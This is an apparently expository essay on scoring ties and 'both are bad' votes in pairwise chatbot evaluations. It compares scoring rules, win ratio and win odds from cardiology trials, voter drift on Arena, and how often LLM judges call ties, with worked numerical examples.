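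Inferring pass rates from the votes is just as uncertain. In the example with 100 prompts, A's answer was acceptable in its 40 wins and the 15 acceptable ties. It may also have been acceptable in some of the 20 comparisons that B won, so A's pass rate lies between 55% and 75%. B's lies between 35% and 75%. B could even have given acceptable answers to 75 prompts and A to only 55, although A won twice as often. This would happen if B's answers were usually acceptable but rarely the better of the two. Ruling this out requires labeling each answer as acceptable or not.

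### Cost, effort and unclear criteria

The two-question ballot requires three judgments where Arena's requires one, and human judgments are expensive. But judges probably spend most of their time reading the answers, which they have to do with either ballot. Sawtooth Software's *None Option/Dual-Response None*, a help page for a survey program, describes the additional time for the second question as minimal for this reason. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which combines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with comparisons, notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to provide than comparisons. If the criterion is a word limit, a program can check it at almost no cost.

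An evaluator also doesn't need labels for every comparison. With labels on a random sample of 1,000 of a model's answers, a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough for most decisions about whether to use a model, even if the ranking uses a million votes.

The burden on raters is a more serious objection for a public website. Paid raters can answer many questions. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, each rater judged 150 sentences, giving an overall verdict on each pair of recordings and then comparing the pair on six separate qualities. The overall verdict was locked before the other questions appeared, so that raters couldn't revise it to match their later answers. But a visitor who comes to Arena for a free answer may leave when a second question appears. The site could ask a random fraction of voters the second question and reveal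 the models' names only after they answer it.

Asking separately also changes the measured rate. According to Sawtooth Software, people say "none" far more often in a dual-response survey than when "none" is one option among several. Many researchers would argue that the higher figure is closer to what people would really buy, but either figure may be inaccurate in absolute terms. Sawtooth Software recommends using the share of "none" answers to compare groups and paying less attention to its absolute level. In AI evaluations, joint-failure rates from a two-question ballot and a four-button ballot therefore shouldn't be treated as the same measure.

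The hardest objection to answer is that many prompts have no clear criterion for failure. Anyone can check whether a notice has more than 50 words, but people will disagree about whether a poem is good enough. If each voter applies a personal standard, the joint-failure rate partly measures how demanding the voters are.

Half credit and the drop rule also depend on the voters' standard of acceptability, because both rely on the same "both are bad" votes. A stricter group of voters will change which comparisons receive half credit or get dropped. Only forced choice needs no such standard, and it gives no failure rate. Recording joint failure as a separate outcome at least makes the dependence visible.

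Evaluators can also write the criterion down, as Dai and colleagues did with their 14 categories, and publish it with the result. For prompts where no criterion is possible, they can accurately describe the figure as the share of comparisons in which these voters rejected both answers, which is a weaker claim than "failure rate". They also need to date the figure, because Chen and colleagues found that voters became harder to satisfy over time.

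## How far the rule moves win rates and rankings

Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts. A wins 300 comparisons, B wins 200, 100 are acceptable ties and 400 are joint failures. Joint failures make up 40% of these comparisons, compared with 17% of votes on Arena in 2023 and 2024, but a test of hard tasks could easily produce this many. The table shows how each rule scores these comparisons.

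| Rule | A's win rate | B's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit for ties and joint failures | 55% | 45% | 35 |
| Full win to both models for each tie or joint failure | 53.3% | 46.7% | 23 |
| Drop joint failures, half credit for ties | 58.3% | 41.7% | 58 |
| Drop joint failures and ties | 60% | 40% | 70 |
| Zero for joint failures, half credit for ties | 35% | 25% | undefined |
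| Zero for joint failures and ties | 30% | 20% | undefined |
| Forced choice, A picked in 60% of joint failures | 59% | 41% | 63 |
| Forced choice, A picked in 30% of joint failures | 47% | 53% | −21 |

Two of these rules are less familiar. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists a full win for both sides ("add") as one of three standard treatments of ties, along with half credit ("spread") and dropping the tie ("forget"). *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side.

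So A's win rate can range from 30% to 60% on the same votes, even without forced choice. A's Elo lead doubles from 35 to 70 points when the evaluator drops ties and joint failures instead of splitting them.

Half of these comparisons have no winner. Dropping them gives A a win rate of 60%, while counting each as half a win gives 55%. If the two models had equal wins, both rules would give 50%. The choice therefore makes a large difference only when many comparisons have no winner and one model clearly leads among the rest.

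Giving both models zero instead of half credit lowers each one's win rate by half the share of comparisons affected, or 20 points for the joint failures in this example. The effect is much smaller in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, where only 6 of 189 comparisons on one benchmark are ties, so its rule lowers the average entry's win rate by about 1.6 points.

### When forced choice puts A behind

Forced choice has the widest range of results. Let q be the share of joint failures in which the judge picks A, and suppose the judge splits the acceptable ties evenly. Then

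win rate of A = 0.35 + 0.4q

A's win rate can range from 35% to 75%, depending on q, the share of comparisons where both answers fail in which the judge prefers A's. If the judge guesses, q is about one half and A gets about 55%, the same as under half credit. If the judge prefers A's failed answers as often as it prefers A in the decisive comparisons, q is 0.6 and A gets 59%.

A falls behind when q is below 0.375, or when it wins fewer than 150 of the 400 joint failures. In general, A falls behind when

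q < ½ − (W_A − W_B) / (2F)

Guessing alone would almost never reverse the order here. A judge who guesses gives A about 200 of the 400, with a standard deviation of 10, so 150 is five standard deviations away. A reversal would require the judge to consistently prefer B's failures, whether for sound reasons or from bias.

A smaller lead is much easier to reverse. If A had 255 wins and B had 245, A would need at least 195 of the 400 joint failures to avoid falling behind, and random guessing would put it behind about 30% of the time.

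### A reversal against a fixed baseline

When two models face only each other, half credit and dropping always put the same one ahead. But many automatic benchmarks never compare the ranked models directly. AlpacaEval, for example, has an LLM judge compare every model with the same baseline, GPT-4 Turbo (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*). It then ranks the models by their win rates against that baseline, and choosing half credit or dropping can reverse the ranking.

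Suppose models X and Y each face the same baseline on the same 1,000 prompts, with no acceptable ties:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the baseline | 400 | 180 |
| Losses | 300 | 120 |
| Joint failures | 300 | 700 |
| Win rate, half credit | 55% | 53% |
| Win rate, joint failures dropped | 57.1% | 60% |
| Win rate, zero for joint failures | 40% | 18% |

X leads under half credit, and Y leads if the evaluator drops joint failures. Under forced choice, either can lead. Suppose the judge picks each model over the baseline in the same share q of that model's joint failures. X's win rate is then 0.4 + 0.3q and Y's is 0.18 + 0.7q, so Y leads when q is above 0.55.

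Yet X meets the criterion more often. Assume that a failing answer never beats an acceptable one. Every decisive comparison contains at least one acceptable answer, since otherwise it would be a joint failure, so the winner must be acceptable. X therefore met the criterion on at least 400 prompts. Y failed on at least 700, so it met the criterion on at most 300. Dropping joint failures favours the model that fails more. (The assumption suits data in which someone has labeled each answer. On Arena's ballot, a voter can name a winner between two failed answers.)

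If the benchmark reuses the baseline's 1,000 answers, the baseline met the criterion on exactly 300 prompts. It beat X on 300, so it met the criterion on at least those, and it failed on the 700 where Y also failed. Dropping Y's joint failures leaves the same 300 prompts, so Y's 60% covers only prompts that the baseline could handle. X lost to the baseline on all 300, but it gave acceptable answers to 400 of the other prompts, where the baseline and Y both failed.

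Y is better on the prompts that the baseline could handle, so its 60% isn't a mistake. But in a direct comparison, X would win those 400 prompts and Y could win at most 300.

### Win ratio, win odds and net benefit

Medical statisticians argue about the same choice. Some trials, especially in cardiology, compare every patient who received the treatment with every patient in the control group. The patient with the better outcome wins. The comparison starts with the most serious outcome, usually death, and moves to the next, such as a heart attack, only if the first doesn't separate the two patients. If nothing separates them, they tie. Statisticians summarise the results in three ways:

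win ratio = wins / losses

win odds = (wins + ½ · ties) / (losses + ½ · ties)

net benefit = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

If the 500 comparisons with no winner count as ties, A's win ratio against B is 300/200 = 1.50, its win odds are 550/450 = 1.22 and its net benefit is 0.10. The win ratio is the 60% win rate expressed as odds, and the win odds are the same for the 55% win rate. The net benefit means that A wins on 10 more prompts per hundred than B does. It also equals the difference between the two models' win rates under half credit and under both zero-credit rules.

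The win ratio and win odds can be far apart when most pairs tie. The IAMI trial gave 2,571 heart attack patients either an influenza vaccine or a placebo and followed them for a year. Rylance, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials*, calculated a win ratio of 1.40 and win odds of 1.04, with 88% of pairs tied. The vaccinated patient did better in about 7% of pairs and the placebo patient in about 5%. This result can be correctly described as 40% more wins or as 2 more wins per hundred pairs, but the first sounds like a much larger effect.

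Statisticians disagree about which number to publish. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, recommend the win ratio alongside the net benefit (which they call the win difference). They advise against the win odds because they think it lacks insight. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, prefer the win odds in most cases because the win ratio ignores ties, which makes the treatment look more effective than it is. Rylance and colleagues consider the win odds essential when there are many ties. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Win statistics (win ratio, win odds, and net benefit)*, suggest using all three, at least when few patients drop out early.

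They all advise against publishing a win ratio alone when ties are common, and this advice applies well to chatbots. A report of a 60% win rate among decisive votes should also give the net benefit, or at least the share of comparisons without a winner.

The choice of measure changes the apparent size of the effect much more than it changes the strength of the evidence. Dong and colleagues show that all three measures test the same hypothesis and give approximately equal test statistics. In the IAMI trial, the p-value was 0.04 for both ratios.

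In one of their simulations, the treatment reduces the risk of an event by the same proportion throughout, but the share of ties falls over time. After one month, few patients have had an event, so about 84% of pairs tie and the win odds are 1.08. After 18 months, about 4% tie and the win odds are 1.63. The win ratio stays near 1.67. A half-credit win rate shifts in the same way when prompts become easier or harder.

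But ties in these trials are usually very different from joint failures. In the IAMI trial, a pair tied when neither patient had any of the listed events, which is a good result for both. A doctor can therefore infer from win odds near 1 that most patients do well with or without the vaccine, whereas the same figure for two chatbots could mean that both usually fail.

Some medical ties are closer to the landlord's problem. If a patient leaves a study early, the later outcome is unknown, and the usual calculation records a tie. Dong and colleagues point out that such ties don't show equal outcomes. Similarly, someone who prefers one answer may still vote "both are bad", and both half credit and the net benefit treat that voter as indifferent.

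### Recomputed leaderboards

On real leaderboards, the rule seems to affect rankings much less than win rates. Chen and colleagues rated 129 models twice from Arena's log of nearly 1.8 million votes, once giving half credit for both ties and joint failures, and once using only the decisive votes. The two sets of ratings correlate at 0.999.

That is strong evidence that dropping and half credit give nearly the same overall order on Arena. But correlation doesn't depend on scale. Arena's decisive share was 64%, and if every pair had that share, dropping the rest would turn a 20-point lead into about 31 points without lowering the correlation. Models with similar ratings can also swap places. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, a correlation of 0.999 would leave typical discrepancies of 4 or 5 points, enough to reverse models that are 2 or 3 points apart.

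*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, recomputed its ranking in 12 ways and got the same order each time. It combined three statistical models (Bradley–Terry with half credit, Davidson and Rao–Kupper) with two selections of tasks and two ways of handling verdicts that depended on the order of the two videos (counting them as ties or leaving them out).

This is reassuring about the choice of tie model and agrees with what Ameli and colleagues found when they fitted several such models to Arena's votes. It is a weaker test of how to score failure, because *ORAV* reports delivery separately instead of counting a missing video as a defeat, so a system doesn't drop in the ranking for failing to produce one.

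Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, simulated the effect of extra ties. They compared the outputs of five text-generation models using an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text, then replaced a growing share of the results with ties. At each level they ran 1,000 trials and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking, giving each model half credit for a tie. Even when half the results were ties, the rankings correlated at about 0.8 with an average ranking of the models.

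With so few models, a correlation of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. If it is a rank correlation, like the others in the paper, it corresponds to two swaps between neighbours among five models. Ties probably don't explain all of that disagreement, because even without added ties the pairwise ranking of six models correlated at only 0.89 with the similarity measure itself. Levtsov and Ustalov add that the result depends on how close the models are and how many comparisons each pair has.

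The simulation also made ties equally likely for every pair, which removes information but doesn't favour any model. In real comparisons, both answers fail more often when both models are weak.

Another of their experiments comes closer to real joint failures. It used nine models that classify comments as toxic or not. Levtsov and Ustalov rounded each model's output to yes or no, so two models tied whenever both were right or both were wrong, which happened in 88% of comparisons. The resulting Bradley–Terry scores put the best model only about 55 Elo points ahead of the worst, although their accuracies were 89.5% and 75.4%. Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that rankings with this many ties need many comparisons to become stable.

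Even so, the ranking was mostly right and correlated at 0.93 with accuracy. Before rounding, when the more confident model could win even if both were right, the correlation was −0.23, so the rule for choosing winners distorted the ranking more than the ties did.

None of these checks scores joint failures differently from ordinary ties, so they can't show how a leaderboard would change if joint failures counted as zero for both models. The rankings would probably change somewhat more on a leaderboard with many weak models, because weak models have the most joint failures and so would lose the most credit.

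### Why the pool of opponents matters

The rule is less likely to change a ranking when the pool of opponents is large and varied. Most pairs on a long leaderboard are far apart in strength, so the rule would have to change their scores a great deal to reverse their order. The order also stays the same if the rule stretches or shrinks all the gaps in score by about the same factor.

Varied opponents also prevent one opponent's failures from dominating a score. The opponent's own failure rate caps the number of joint failures. The baseline in the example failed on 70% of prompts, so Y could have 700 joint failures with it. A baseline that failed on 5% would allow at most 50, so replacing half credit with zero would lower a win rate by at most 2.5 points. But such a strong baseline beats most models almost every time, so the evaluator needs more prompts to tell weak models apart.

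In a pool, X and Y would also face each other, and adding those comparisons corrects their order even in the case least favourable to X. In that case, Y wins all 300 of the prompts it could possibly win against X, and X wins 400. A Bradley–Terry fit to the decisive results of all three pairs then puts X about 34 points ahead of Y, whereas Y was 20 points ahead when the fit used only results against the baseline.

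When every model is compared with every other, a simple average of win rates may be enough to rank them. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) prove in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, ranking models by their average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent gives the same order as ranking them by strength. That chance is easy to estimate when every opponent is equally likely. However, the theorem covers only comparisons that end in a win or a loss.

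Xu and colleagues compared a fixed baseline with a full round robin, using 20 models and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The ranking changed with the choice of baseline. Switching to a round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4% and Kendall's τ from 0.821 to 0.863. The change in τ means that the number of model pairs ordered differently from Arena fell from about 17 to 13 out of 190.

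The improvement is modest, and the study addressed a different problem. Its judge sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and it gave probabilities instead of ties or "both bad" verdicts. But the weakness is the same, because the peculiarities of a single baseline affect every model's score.

Because a round robin requires many comparisons, Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that matches a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. For a leaderboard of 20, this reduces the number of opponents from 19 to 5. The matching could be a disadvantage when joint failures are common, because a weak model would face mostly weak opponents and both would fail more often.

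Even with a large pool of votes, changing the rule can reverse the order of two nearly level models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing a few votes can change which models rank at the top of an Arena-style leaderboard. Changing the rule rescores far more votes, over a third of them in Arena's case. The new rule treats all models alike, so it won't necessarily reverse a close pair, but a lead that depends on a handful of votes can't be relied on to survive the change. If first place changes with the rule, the evaluator should report the two models as tied for practical purposes.

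### What a report must state

A reader who wants to recompute a result under another rule needs the following:

- For every pair of models, the four counts: wins for each side, acceptable ties and joint failures.
- The options on the ballot, and the instructions that told judges when to choose "tie" or "both are bad".
- Whether the published figure keeps or drops ties and joint failures, and how much credit each model gets for them.
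- Which votes the evaluator removed before counting, and why.
- Any weights, and how several judgments of the same two answers became one result.
- For a rating, the statistical model and the score that fixes the scale.

The number of removed votes can be large. According to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), Arena's official notebook thins out votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, which cuts the log from 1,799,991 votes to 1,670,250. Weights also matter, because raw vote counts wouldn't reproduce the ratings in *CoArena*, which gives each comparison a weight of up to 1 for the strength of its evidence and counts a comparison judged by several people only once.

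Publishing the counts takes little space. *ORAV* prints the wins, losses and ties of each pair of systems under the win rate. *The efficacy of finerenone on hierarchical composite endpoint analysed using win statistics*, a report on a heart failure trial, gives wins of 17.8% and losses of 15.2%, along with a win ratio of 1.17, win odds of 1.05 and a net benefit of 2.6%. A reader can check all three measures from the two percentages.

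If a report gives no counts, a reader can sometimes recover part of them. CRAN's *Win Odds, Win Ratio, and Net Benefit*, a guide to a package for the R statistical language, describes a function that turns a win ratio, win odds and a total into wins, losses and ties. The same works with win rates:

share of decisive comparisons = (half-credit win rate − 50%) / (win rate among decisive comparisons − 50%)

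For A, this is 5/10, or one half. So 500 of the 1,000 comparisons were decisive, and A won 60% of them, or 300, while B won 200. The method fails when both win rates are 50%, and rounding makes it unreliable when they are close to 50%. It also can't divide the other 500 comparisons into 100 acceptable ties and 400 joint failures, a split that only the evaluator can supply.

Even with all four counts, a reader can't calculate a forced-choice result without q, or calculate any of the other win rates from forced-choice votes alone.

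## Whether "both bad" means the same thing across time, people and automatic judges

Suppose a leaderboard reports that two models both failed on 15% of prompts last year and 23% this year. If neither model has changed, the increase must come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site runs. Chen and colleagues found an increase of about this size on Arena and tried to find the cause.

### Stricter votes on unchanged models

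Chen and colleagues kept only the votes on pairs in which both models had a fixed version, either a dated snapshot that the vendor says does not change, such as gpt-4-0613, or a model with published weights. They excluded names that can refer to a changing product, such as gemini-pro. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

They then fitted a simple equation to the votes:

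chance of "both are bad" = baseline for this pair + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how votes on the same two models changed over time. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%.

A simpler check, without regression, is to compare the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

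The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs that Arena ran for about two months or less, so the 15-month trend combines many shorter trends. Among the few pairs with votes spanning at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

The extra "both bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ordinary ties hardly changed (−0.09 points a month, standard error 0.22). The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell in the first months of the log, when Arena had few votes on a small set of early models, and was flat in 2024.

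A rise in "both are bad" votes affects each scoring rule differently. Between January and August 2024, their share rose by about 14 points within model pairs, and the stronger model would have won roughly two thirds of the decisive votes they replaced. Its win rate would stay the same if "both are bad" votes were dropped, and fall by about 2 points if they counted as half a win for each model. If they counted as zero for both, the stronger model would lose about 9 points and the weaker one about 5, even though neither model had changed.

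The drift can also hide progress. In May 2023, 19.4% of all Arena votes were "both are bad", and in August 2024, 20.6% were. Yet Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against a typical model from May 2023.

### Prompts, serving, interface and voters

Chen and colleagues tested four other explanations. The table shows the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes that remained in their main tests.

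| Possible cause | Test | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| | Keep only easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Keep only dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| | Keep only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to Arena's voting page | Measure the trend only between major changes | 2.61 |
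| | Measure the trend only between changes of any size | 1.03 |
| New voters | Follow the same voter over time | 1.90 |
| | Follow the same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

The rise remained in every test, but some tests are weaker than others. Prompts are the hardest cause to rule out because the vote log doesn't contain their text. Ideally, people would judge answers to the same prompts at different dates. The closest available test keeps only prompts that recur often. It gives a rise of 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, which is consistent with no rise.

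Chen and colleagues also calculated that unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole trend. This main estimate assumes that a full description of the prompts would explain 2.6% of the variation in votes, only slightly more than the 2.0% that the measured features explain. If a full description could explain 10%, the multiple falls to 2.7. Unmeasured difficulty still seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, but it could explain part of it.

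A company can give a fixed model a new system prompt or a lower limit on answer length. Many such changes would alter how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues looked for models with stable answer lengths. Only 8 of the 40 they checked qualified. The rise for pairs of these models is smaller in percentage points, but their average started lower, at 11.9%, so the proportional rise is about the same.

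Arena's developers changed the voting page 56 times in this period. At the eleven major changes, the "both are bad" share rose or fell by 1.6 points on average, no more than at arbitrary dates chosen for comparison.

On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, traffic surged and the "both are bad" share rose by almost 9 points. Slowly rising standards probably don't explain such a sudden jump. Different visitors or requests may be responsible. Without that last week, the overall trend is 1.56 points a month.

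A changing crowd can't explain all of the trend either, because individual voters also became stricter. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers for at least a month each. LMSYS derived the identifiers from network addresses, so one identifier may cover a whole household or office. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" on the same pair for each month later they arrived.

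### What the votes can't tell apart

These results support the view that the people judging became harder to satisfy, but they leave two questions open.

If voters start rejecting answers they used to accept, they may have raised their acceptance threshold or started reading more closely. For example, a landlord who used to accept a notice three words over the limit and now rejects it may once have tolerated the extra words, or may never have counted. The vote is the same in both cases, so Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to separate the two. Judges can then say whether they noticed the flaw as well as whether they accept the answer.

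The second question is why voters changed. People may have got used to better AI, but anything else that grew steadily over those months, perhaps media coverage or the use of chatbots at work, would fit the votes equally well. This is because the average rating of the models on Arena rose in almost a straight line over time (correlation 0.99).

If better models raise people's standards, they don't seem to do it immediately. After seeing a strong model in one comparison, voters were no more likely to reject both answers in the next. This is consistent with standards that rise gradually over many experiences, but also with exposure having no effect. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people see stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

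The log ends in August 2024, so it also leaves open whether voters have kept getting stricter since.

### Correcting with unchanged models

If voters become stricter towards all models equally, an evaluator can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the results of others. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shifts in "both are bad" votes using only unchanged pairs without that model, then subtracted those shifts from its results.

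Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rises from 15% in January to 24% in June. Over the same months, the share on unchanged pairs of other models rises by 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points gives a corrected June figure of 16%, so at most 1 point of the increase is specific to the model.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, 17 of them had a significant upward trend, so someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them had got worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

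The method removes any shift that the pairs share, so the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the shift came from stricter voters, harder prompts or a new voting page. Subtracting the same number of points from every model seems reasonable here, because the monthly rise was similar for the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points) and the strongest third (1.75).

But an evaluator should not always remove the drift. Suppose people used to ask for a draft program to fix themselves, and now ask for one that has to run unattended. An answer with a small bug was acceptable before and fails now. The extra "both are bad" votes reflect a real change in what people need, and someone choosing a model today should see them. Someone asking whether a company has quietly made its model worse needs the corrected figure. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

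Developers face the same choice when they train a model on labels of acceptable and unacceptable answers from several years, because similar answers can carry opposite labels. The newer labels are more relevant if the aim is to match what users want now, but the older ones need adjusting if the aim is a fixed standard.

### How often automatic judges call a tie

An LLM judge with fixed weights won't become stricter over time. But evaluators switch judges and rewrite the judges' instructions, and either change can alter the labels far more than 15 months of drift did on Arena.

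In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models compare short arguments from online debates. The models judged 13,952 pairs for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, and could answer only "A", "B" or "Tie". Each model worked under three sets of instructions: one with only a request for a verdict, one with criteria to think through first, and one with a worked example of each possible answer. The table shows how often some of the models called a tie on logical quality. The people who judged the same pairs did so 14.4% of the time.

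| Judge | Bare question | Criteria listed | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 92.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama-8B | 21.8% | 34.8% | 2.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 50.7% | 15.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama-70B | 2.5% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.9% | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| Command-R-104B | 12.4% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

The largest models generally called fewer ties than the smaller ones, but neither size nor instructions alone can predict the rate. Worked examples nearly eliminated ties for Mistral-7B but more than doubled them for Command-R-104B.

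Mistral-7B declared fewer ties when it was given worked examples, but that didn't mean it had become better at telling the arguments apart. It picked the second argument in 95% of the logic comparisons. Averaged over the three qualities, its agreement with people rose from 27% to 39%, but the correlation between its ranking of the arguments and the human ranking fell from 0.23 to 0.08. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have preferred the version that ranked the arguments less well, although the 0.08 is an average of correlations that varied a lot between the three qualities.

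Mistral-7B gave the same verdict in all three runs on every comparison, under all three sets of instructions, so asking it again wouldn't have exposed the problem. A judge can apply a label with perfect consistency and still apply it by quite different criteria than people do.

### Scoring a judge when people call a tie

A judge's rate of agreement with people can include the comparisons that people called a tie or leave them out. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for judges of AI-built web pages. Human experts called 109 of the benchmark's 654 pairs of pages a tie. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts on 70.3% of all pairs and on 83.5% of those with a winner.

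The two percentages also show how many ties each judge recognised. GPT-4.1 was right on 460 of the 654 pairs and on 455 of the 545 with a winner, so it recognised only 5 of the 109 ties. Claude 4 Sonnet recognised 11, and Qwen2.5-14B, the least accurate judge overall, recognised 39.

The scoring method partly explains this. Each judge rated both pages from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, so totals could range from 13 to 65. Li and colleagues recorded a tie only if the totals differed by at most 1 point. Two pages that a person finds equally good could easily differ by 2 points, and a wider margin would have produced more ties.

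Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a way to choose that margin. They studied automatic scores for machine translation and measured

accuracy = (pairs put in the right order + ties correctly predicted) / all pairs

Many scoring systems almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so this formula would put them at a disadvantage. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count two scores as tied if they differ by less than a set margin. They try every possible margin and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. They call this tie calibration.

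How ties are scored can change which judge looks best. On English–German translations, a GPT-4-based judge ranked first of 18 under one older measure and fifteenth under another, mainly because the two measures handled its many ties differently. It ranked sixth under calibrated accuracy.

Accuracy still needs a baseline. More than half of the pairs in that dataset were ties, so a "judge" that always answered "tie" scored 53.4%, not far below the best system's 60.5%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore also calculate two figures for ties alone:

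precision = ties that both judge and people called / all ties the judge called
recall = ties that both judge and people called / all ties people called

GPT-4.1's recall on the web pages was 5/109, or about 5%, which neither of its agreement figures makes obvious.

A margin that suits one dataset may not suit another. For Chinese–English translation, people rated 23% of pairs as ties in the 2021 data and 41% in the 2022 data, and the best margin for either year worked poorly for the other. Choosing the margin on the test data is fair when comparing judges, since each gets its best margin. To estimate how a judge will perform on new data, an evaluator should set the margin on one sample and test it on another.

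None of this tests whether a judge can recognise a joint failure. Two excellent translations and two terrible ones can both have a score difference of zero, so a margin treats them alike. In the English–German data, about three quarters of the tied pairs were two error-free translations. A system could get most of the credit for ties by recognising those pairs, even if it couldn't detect joint failures.

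Deutsch and colleagues suggest first finding the score above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrating the margin on the remaining pairs. An evaluator could add a second cut-off at the bottom of the scale as an acceptance threshold.

Asking the judge directly would be simpler, but the judges of arguments and web pages had no label for joint failure. When Li and colleagues asked for a verdict without scores, they told the judge to answer "tie" if the pages were equally good or both unsatisfactory. A proper test would offer "both acceptable" and "both fail" as separate options and calculate precision and recall for each. The judge would also need to see each pair in both orders. Some evaluators record a tie when the verdict changes with the order, but Li and colleagues found that true ties were no more common than wins or losses among these pairs.

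### Making the label more reliable

The easiest improvement is to write down the criterion for "both bad". Li and colleagues started with votes from a web-development version of Arena but replaced the original labels, partly because they thought "both are bad" was too ambiguous.

Two experts labeled 100 pairs without written criteria and then 50 pairs with a detailed rubric for each request. The table shows how often the experts agreed.

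| | All pairs | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| With a rubric written by people | 92.0% | 95.5% |

So the experts already agreed on which page was better when there was a winner. They disagreed mostly about whether there was one, and the rubric seems to have reduced that disagreement. The samples were small and the experts were two of the study's own authors, so other raters may improve less. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the rubric covers what users care about.

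Writing a rubric took about 20 minutes per request. When a language model wrote the rubrics instead, agreement was almost as high, at 90.0%.

A written criterion also lets an evaluator check each answer separately. LLM judges seem to do this better with pass-or-fail tests than with scales. Among pairs where people preferred one page, GPT-4o gave a higher score to that page 64% of the time when it graded pages one at a time on five-point scales, and 75% of the time when it used pass-or-fail tests.

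But errors on single answers can seriously distort a joint-failure rate. Li and colleagues had automatic judges decide whether 502 tasks, such as clicking a tab to open a list, worked on a web page. GPT-4.1 read the page's code, while UI-TARS-1.5, an AI agent, operated the page. Each was right 75.1% of the time, but GPT-4.1 passed about 43% of the tasks that didn't work, while UI-TARS-1.5 failed about 30% of those that did.

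The next table shows what would happen if these judges labeled pairs of answers, assuming that a judge's errors on the two answers are independent.

| Judge | Joint failures it would find | Pairs of working answers it would call joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 32% | 1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 66% | 9% |

GPT-4.1 would miss two thirds of joint failures because it has to reject both answers to record a joint failure. An evaluator using UI-TARS-1.5 to compare two excellent models could report a joint-failure rate of 9% when the true rate is close to zero. These judges date from 2025, and current models probably make fewer mistakes, but the evaluator still needs to measure how often a judge misses joint failures and how often it reports false ones, using answers that people have checked.

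To detect drift, an evaluator can keep some unchanged models in the comparison, as Arena happened to do. Chen and colleagues point out that saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter test, because then the prompts can't change either. The sample has to be fairly large, because at 1.71 points a month, the "both are bad" share rises by only about 5 points in a quarter. With 500 votes on saved pairs each quarter, the margin of error on the change is also about 5 points, and with 2,000 votes it is about 2.5. The evaluator can also use the saved pairs to check whether a new LLM judge, or new instructions for the old one, has changed how the label is applied.

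An evaluator should measure agreement on joint failure itself, since overall agreement can look high just because most comparisons aren't joint failures. Suppose two people each label 170 of 1,000 comparisons "both are bad", about the same share as on Arena, and 100 of those comparisons are the same. They also agree that 760 comparisons are not joint failures, so their overall agreement is 86%. But when one of them calls a comparison a joint failure, the other agrees only 59% of the time. If each had picked 170 comparisons at random, they would have agreed on about 72% of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore only about 0.5.
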